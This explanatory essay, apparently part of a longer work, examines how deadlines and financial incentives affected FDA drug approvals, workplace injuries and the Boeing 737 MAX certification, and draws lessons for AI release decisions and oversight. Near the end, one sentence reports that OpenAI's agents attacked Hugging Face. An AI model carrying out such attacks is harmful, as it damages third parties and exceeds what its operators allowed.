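A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. In 2008 the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. No law required the agency to meet those deadlines, but it had accepted them in return for fees that drug companies paid to fund much of the work. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

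*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data and the conclusion, and the authors published a correction, so the original estimates are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

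A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) supports the general finding. Drug approvals again clustered before deadlines, and the drugs approved just before them had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts.

Drugs approved just before a deadline may also have more problems later because reviewers take longest over the drugs that worry them. In an invented example, 80 of 100 drugs are straightforward and 2% of those turn out to have a serious problem, while the other 20 are difficult and 10% of those do. If reviewers finish the straightforward drugs early and work on the difficult ones until the deadline, the last drugs they approve will have five times the rate of serious problems of the earlier ones, even if nobody rushed.

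Calendar dates provide a better test, since there is no obvious reason for difficult drugs to finish their reviews in December. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. In a summary of the research, Cohen and colleagues reported that December accounted for 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. An even spread would put about 8.3% in each month.

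The drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most, as one would expect if haste caused the harm. Other explanations are possible. For example, regulators might clear their most doubtful cases at the end of the year. Or companies might press hardest for the drugs they expect to sell most widely, and widely used drugs produce more reports of harm.

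The surges occurred without explicit quotas or incentives. Cohen and colleagues think regulators hurry to reach an informal target for the month or year. The FDA had money at stake in its formal deadlines because it depended on the fees, but it earned nothing extra for finishing reviews by Christmas. None of these regulators held shares that would rise when a drug reached the market.

People who met an informal deadline may have gained nothing personally except the satisfaction of finishing a pile of work before a holiday. An AI company could therefore give every release decision to people without a financial stake, such as Anthropic's trustees, and still get hasty decisions before a conference or the end of a quarter.

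The harm from a hasty approval can take years to appear, and by then the people who approved the drug may have moved to other jobs. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* describes research finding that half of new "black box" warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, came within seven years of a drug's introduction. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* examined US data on drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018 and found that 31 of the drugs had a serious safety event, on average 4.0 years after approval.

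Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. A government could require its regulator to spread approvals more evenly over time. It could also put some drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank", where reviewers would examine them again before final approval. Both would delay some useful drugs, which would harm patients waiting for them.

### Injuries at companies that just met their forecasts

The executives in the previous section's survey said they would cut spending to avoid missing a profit target. They had reason to fear even a small miss. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that eBay's share price fell 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below analysts' forecasts. A company with 100 million shares needs only $1 million more profit to earn an extra cent per share, and its managers might find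 that money by cutting training or making staff work faster.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether more workers get hurt at companies under pressure to meet earnings expectations. They took injury records that employers had to submit to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and matched each workplace to its parent company. The data covered 2002 to 2011 and included more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

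Outsiders can't see which managers felt under pressure, so Caskey and Ozel inferred it from the gap between profit and forecast. They treated companies that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share as the most likely to have strained to reach it. They compared these with other companies, including those that beat the forecast by more and those that missed it.

At workplaces whose owners had just met or beaten the forecast, the median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. For a site with 1,000 workers, that is five or six more injuries a year. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the companies. After adjustment, the increase was between 5% and 15% according to UCLA Anderson Review, and roughly 12% according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

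Caskey and Ozel found signs that both heavier workloads and lower spending contributed. At companies that just met their forecasts, a 10% rise in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to other companies. On that estimate, even a large increase in workload would explain only a small part of a 12% difference in injuries. Injuries also rose when these companies cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Companies don't publish their safety spending separately, so the researchers could not measure how much of the cuts came from safety.

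The study doesn't prove that profit targets caused the injuries. Companies that barely meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how well they are run. Because the injury records are yearly, they also can't show whether injuries became more common in the weeks before a company closed its accounts.

Some of the errors could hide part of a real effect. A company that cut corners and missed its forecast anyway ended up in the comparison group, while one that met its forecast by luck counted as a company under pressure. Both errors would make the two groups look more alike. The records also left out less serious injuries.

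The difference was smaller where injuries cost employers more. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence, and 4.8% lower in states where employers paid high premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured staff. Companies that relied on government contracts also had lower rates, probably because governments can reject bidders with poor safety records.

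These patterns fit the decision rule, because premiums and lost contracts make the company bear more of the harm. An AI developer might respond similarly if an insurer raised its premium after each serious incident, or if government buyers refused models from developers with bad records. The effect would probably depend on whether insurers and buyers learned about the incidents.

### Other kinds of financial pressure

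UCLA Anderson Review describes several later studies with similar results. Qian and colleagues (2023) found that injury rates were 10% higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that US companies released 15% more toxic substances when their results were close enough to the forecast that managers could affect whether they met it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) linked injuries to debt and cash shortages, which may be the closest parallel to an AI developer with large computing bills.

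Pressure from head office can also undo the benefits of supervision. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found fewer workplace violations at sites that managers could easily reach from headquarters. But when those managers were under pressure to meet a profit forecast, the easily reached sites had more violations. More attention from senior managers to a safety team may therefore help or hurt, depending on what those managers want.

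The same two researchers found in 2021 that workers made more safety complaints where unemployment benefits were higher. They think better benefits made retaliation less costly to the workers. This supports the argument about exit agreements that people speak out more readily when they have less to lose, although these workers risked their wages rather than millions of dollars in shares.

Financial interests can improve safety too. A 2020 study, described by UCLA Anderson Review, found that workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies and took them off the stock market. These companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts. The new owners also planned to sell them later, and buyers or stock market investors would examine their safety records first.

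This result is more striking because private-equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy a company, and Cohn and Wardlaw's findings suggest that borrowing leads to more injuries. But an expected sale seems to have reduced injuries, perhaps because a clean safety record would raise the price.

An AI company preparing for an IPO might have a similar reason to reduce visible risks. The incentive would be weaker for faults that investors couldn't find, and a model's hidden abilities are much harder to check than an injury log. When a sale is planned several years ahead, problems caused by neglecting safety also have time to appear in the company's record first, whereas an employee who can sell shares next month may leave before they do.

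### The 737 MAX and the price of a simulator

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been leaning toward designing a new airplane, but in 2011 it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead, reportedly after American Airlines warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. One industry analyst put the cost of updating the 737 at about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for a new design.

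The result was the 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation into both crashes.

Flight software was central to the crashes. The larger engines sat farther forward and higher on the wings, which could make the plane's nose rise too steeply in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically by moving part of the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried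 to raise it.

Boeing's employees worked under time pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, told investigators that one of its mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing whether changes to the plane's electronics had broken anything.

Boeing gave Michael Teal, chief engineer of the 737 MAX program, restricted stock options after the plane's first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the production schedule. That March, Teal approved a change that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. He later said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

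The options alone don't show that Teal approved the change for money. Boeing may have decided on the reward afterward, and then he couldn't have been working toward it. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, and a chief engineer with no options could have made the same mistake. Still, the options gave other managers an example of what the company rewarded.

A contract with Southwest Airlines gave Boeing a much clearer financial incentive. The contract, signed in December 2011, committed Boeing to cutting the price of each 737 MAX by at least $1 million if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options to buy another 191 planes, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

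The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made a profit of $12 million to $15 million on each plane, so the discount would have taken about 7% or 8% of that profit. The discount gave Boeing a direct financial interest in a safety decision by its regulator, much as the AGI clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft an interest in how AGI was defined.

The crashes cost Boeing far more. By January 2020 it put the cost at almost $19 billion, about 49 times the largest possible discount to Southwest. If those were the only sums involved, simulator training would have been worth its cost to Boeing as long as it lowered the chance of such a loss by more than about 2.1 percentage points:

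$391 million / $19 billion = 0.021

The real threshold was probably higher, because other airlines also wanted to avoid the training and might have bought from Airbus instead. Managers who thought a disaster was very unlikely could therefore have opposed the training even if they knew how much one would cost the company. A large liability is a weak deterrent when managers underestimate the chance of an accident.

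In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX, activated without a pilot's command. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or airlines about the test, though the rules didn't require it to.

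### A new function under an old name

The 737 already had a system called Speed Trim, which also adjusted the tail automatically. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed whether to describe MCAS as something new or as part of Speed Trim. According to their minutes, emphasizing a "new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A related record includes a complaint that "every new buzzword" meant costs for Boeing and its customers, because they would have to change manuals and training.

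The group decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorized by the FAA to represent its interests agreed.

The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the Speed Trim system. But MCAS moved the tail faster than the older function did, and Boeing had not used it on a commercial passenger plane before.

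The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had described MCAS in early briefings as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers gave it less attention in their review. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had sent pieces of information to separate groups at the FAA, which made it hard for FAA staff to see how the whole system worked.

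The panel thought the FAA would probably have asked for a formal paper on MCAS if its technical staff had understood the details. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the part of the tail that MCAS moved could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose. The panel made this judgment after the crashes had drawn attention to MCAS.

The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots who switch to a new version of a plane. Boeing wanted Level B, which pilots can complete with lectures or computer lessons. On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's managers had approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove mentions of MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this learned of the more powerful version only after the first crash.

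Pilots therefore had little chance to learn that the software existed. Indonesian investigators wrote that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the ordinary Speed Trim function. Boeing had also considered a light to warn of MCAS failure, but dropped it and relied on the existing Speed Trim light.

Boeing's label resembles OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model". But the evidence about motive is much better for Boeing, because its employees wrote that they wanted to avoid costs, more training and a more demanding review.

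### How far the evidence on Boeing goes

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it argued that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the software by name and had called it "new". The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had sometimes done so. They also noted that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting, and they could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change to MCAS with its request to remove the software from the manual.

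The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harshest conclusions about Boeing's culture therefore deserve some caution, but the minutes and the Southwest contract are harder to dismiss as politics. An internal FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had followed the agency's rules in certifying the plane, but noted that the FAA had accepted assumptions from the company.

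Competition could have led Boeing to many of the same decisions without the Southwest contract. Airlines save money when pilots can switch planes without simulator training, and Airbus already had a more efficient plane to sell. The passages the committee published from the 2013 minutes mention training and cost but not Southwest. The contract raised the cost of a training requirement, but Boeing would probably have resisted one anyway.

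The contract is still better evidence of a harmful incentive than anything in the AI cases so far. It tied a known sum to a regulator's safety decision, and the company that stood to lose the money strongly influenced what the regulator knew.

### How AI releases differ

AI companies face similar pressures, but drugs, workplaces and airplanes differ from AI models in ways that affect how far this evidence applies to AI. Open-weight models also differ from hosted ones, which run on the developer's computers.

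| Product or activity | When harm appears | Who can see it | Must a regulator approve it first? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Often after years | Patients notice symptoms, but it may take data on many patients to identify the cause | Yes | Yes, though patients may already have taken it |
| Faster work at a factory | Within hours or days | The injured worker and colleagues, then the employer | Usually not | Managers can slow the work down the next day |
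| 737 MAX | The first fatal crash came 17 months after the plane entered service | Everyone sees a crash, but few people saw the test results | Yes | Regulators can ground every plane |
| Hosted AI model | Anywhere from minutes to years | Users see their own cases, and the developer may see many more | Not in the United States | The developer can switch it off |
| Open-weight AI model | Anywhere from minutes to years | Anyone can study the model, but nobody can see all its uses | Not in the United States | Not once people have copies |

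Some AI harm appears almost immediately, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Managers have a strong reason to prevent accidents that will happen while they still hold their shares. Other harm, like a drug's side effects, can take longer to appear. It could take years to learn whether a chatbot makes its users more isolated or dependent. The average rare-disease drug in the study had its first serious safety event after four years. If an AI fault took that long to emerge, Anthropic's employees could have sold all their shares long before it hurt the company.

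The injury studies were possible because the government required thousands of workplaces to count injuries in a similar way. The program that Caskey and Ozel used lost its funding after 2011 and no longer collects data. Nobody has a comparable record for AI developers. A researcher who relied on companies' own disclosures would probably miss many incidents, as California's case against OpenAI suggests. A company that reported its failures honestly would also look more dangerous than one that kept quiet.

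If AI companies had to report incidents using common definitions, researchers could do a similar study of AI. They could compare incidents following launches that came just before a funding round or lock-up release with incidents following other launches. They would need many launches, because the difference in the injury study was only about 12%, and a dozen cases would be too few to detect an effect of that size.

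Requiring a regulator's approval would let someone outside the company stop a release. The drug studies suggest that the regulator would have deadlines of its own and might make its worst decisions just before them. The 737 MAX shows how much an approval depends on information from the company. The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to do some of its work. In a 2016 survey of those employees, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

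An AI regulator would be tempted to make a similar arrangement, because developers have much of the expertise and most of the computing power. It could protect itself better by running its own tests and asking for all results on a dangerous ability, including those the company considers irrelevant. Boeing did not have to hand over the simulator result. A rule covering such tests would have given the FAA a reason to question the four-second assumption before the plane carried passengers.

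A hosted model is easier to withdraw than an airplane or a drug. The 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash, and the FAA grounded it three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. A developer could shut down a hosted model within minutes, so a hasty release may do less damage if someone notices the fault quickly and the company is willing to lose the revenue. But withdrawal can't undo an attack or recover stolen weights.

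Developers could adapt the holding tank for hosted models. If a company approved a model in the last few days before a fixed launch date, it could offer the model to a small group of customers first. Reviewers who had no part in the launch would repeat the safety assessment two weeks later, before the general release. The company would have to wait until after this second review to announce the general release date, or the reviewers would face a deadline too. For an open-weight model, the company would have to complete both reviews before giving a copy to anyone outside it.
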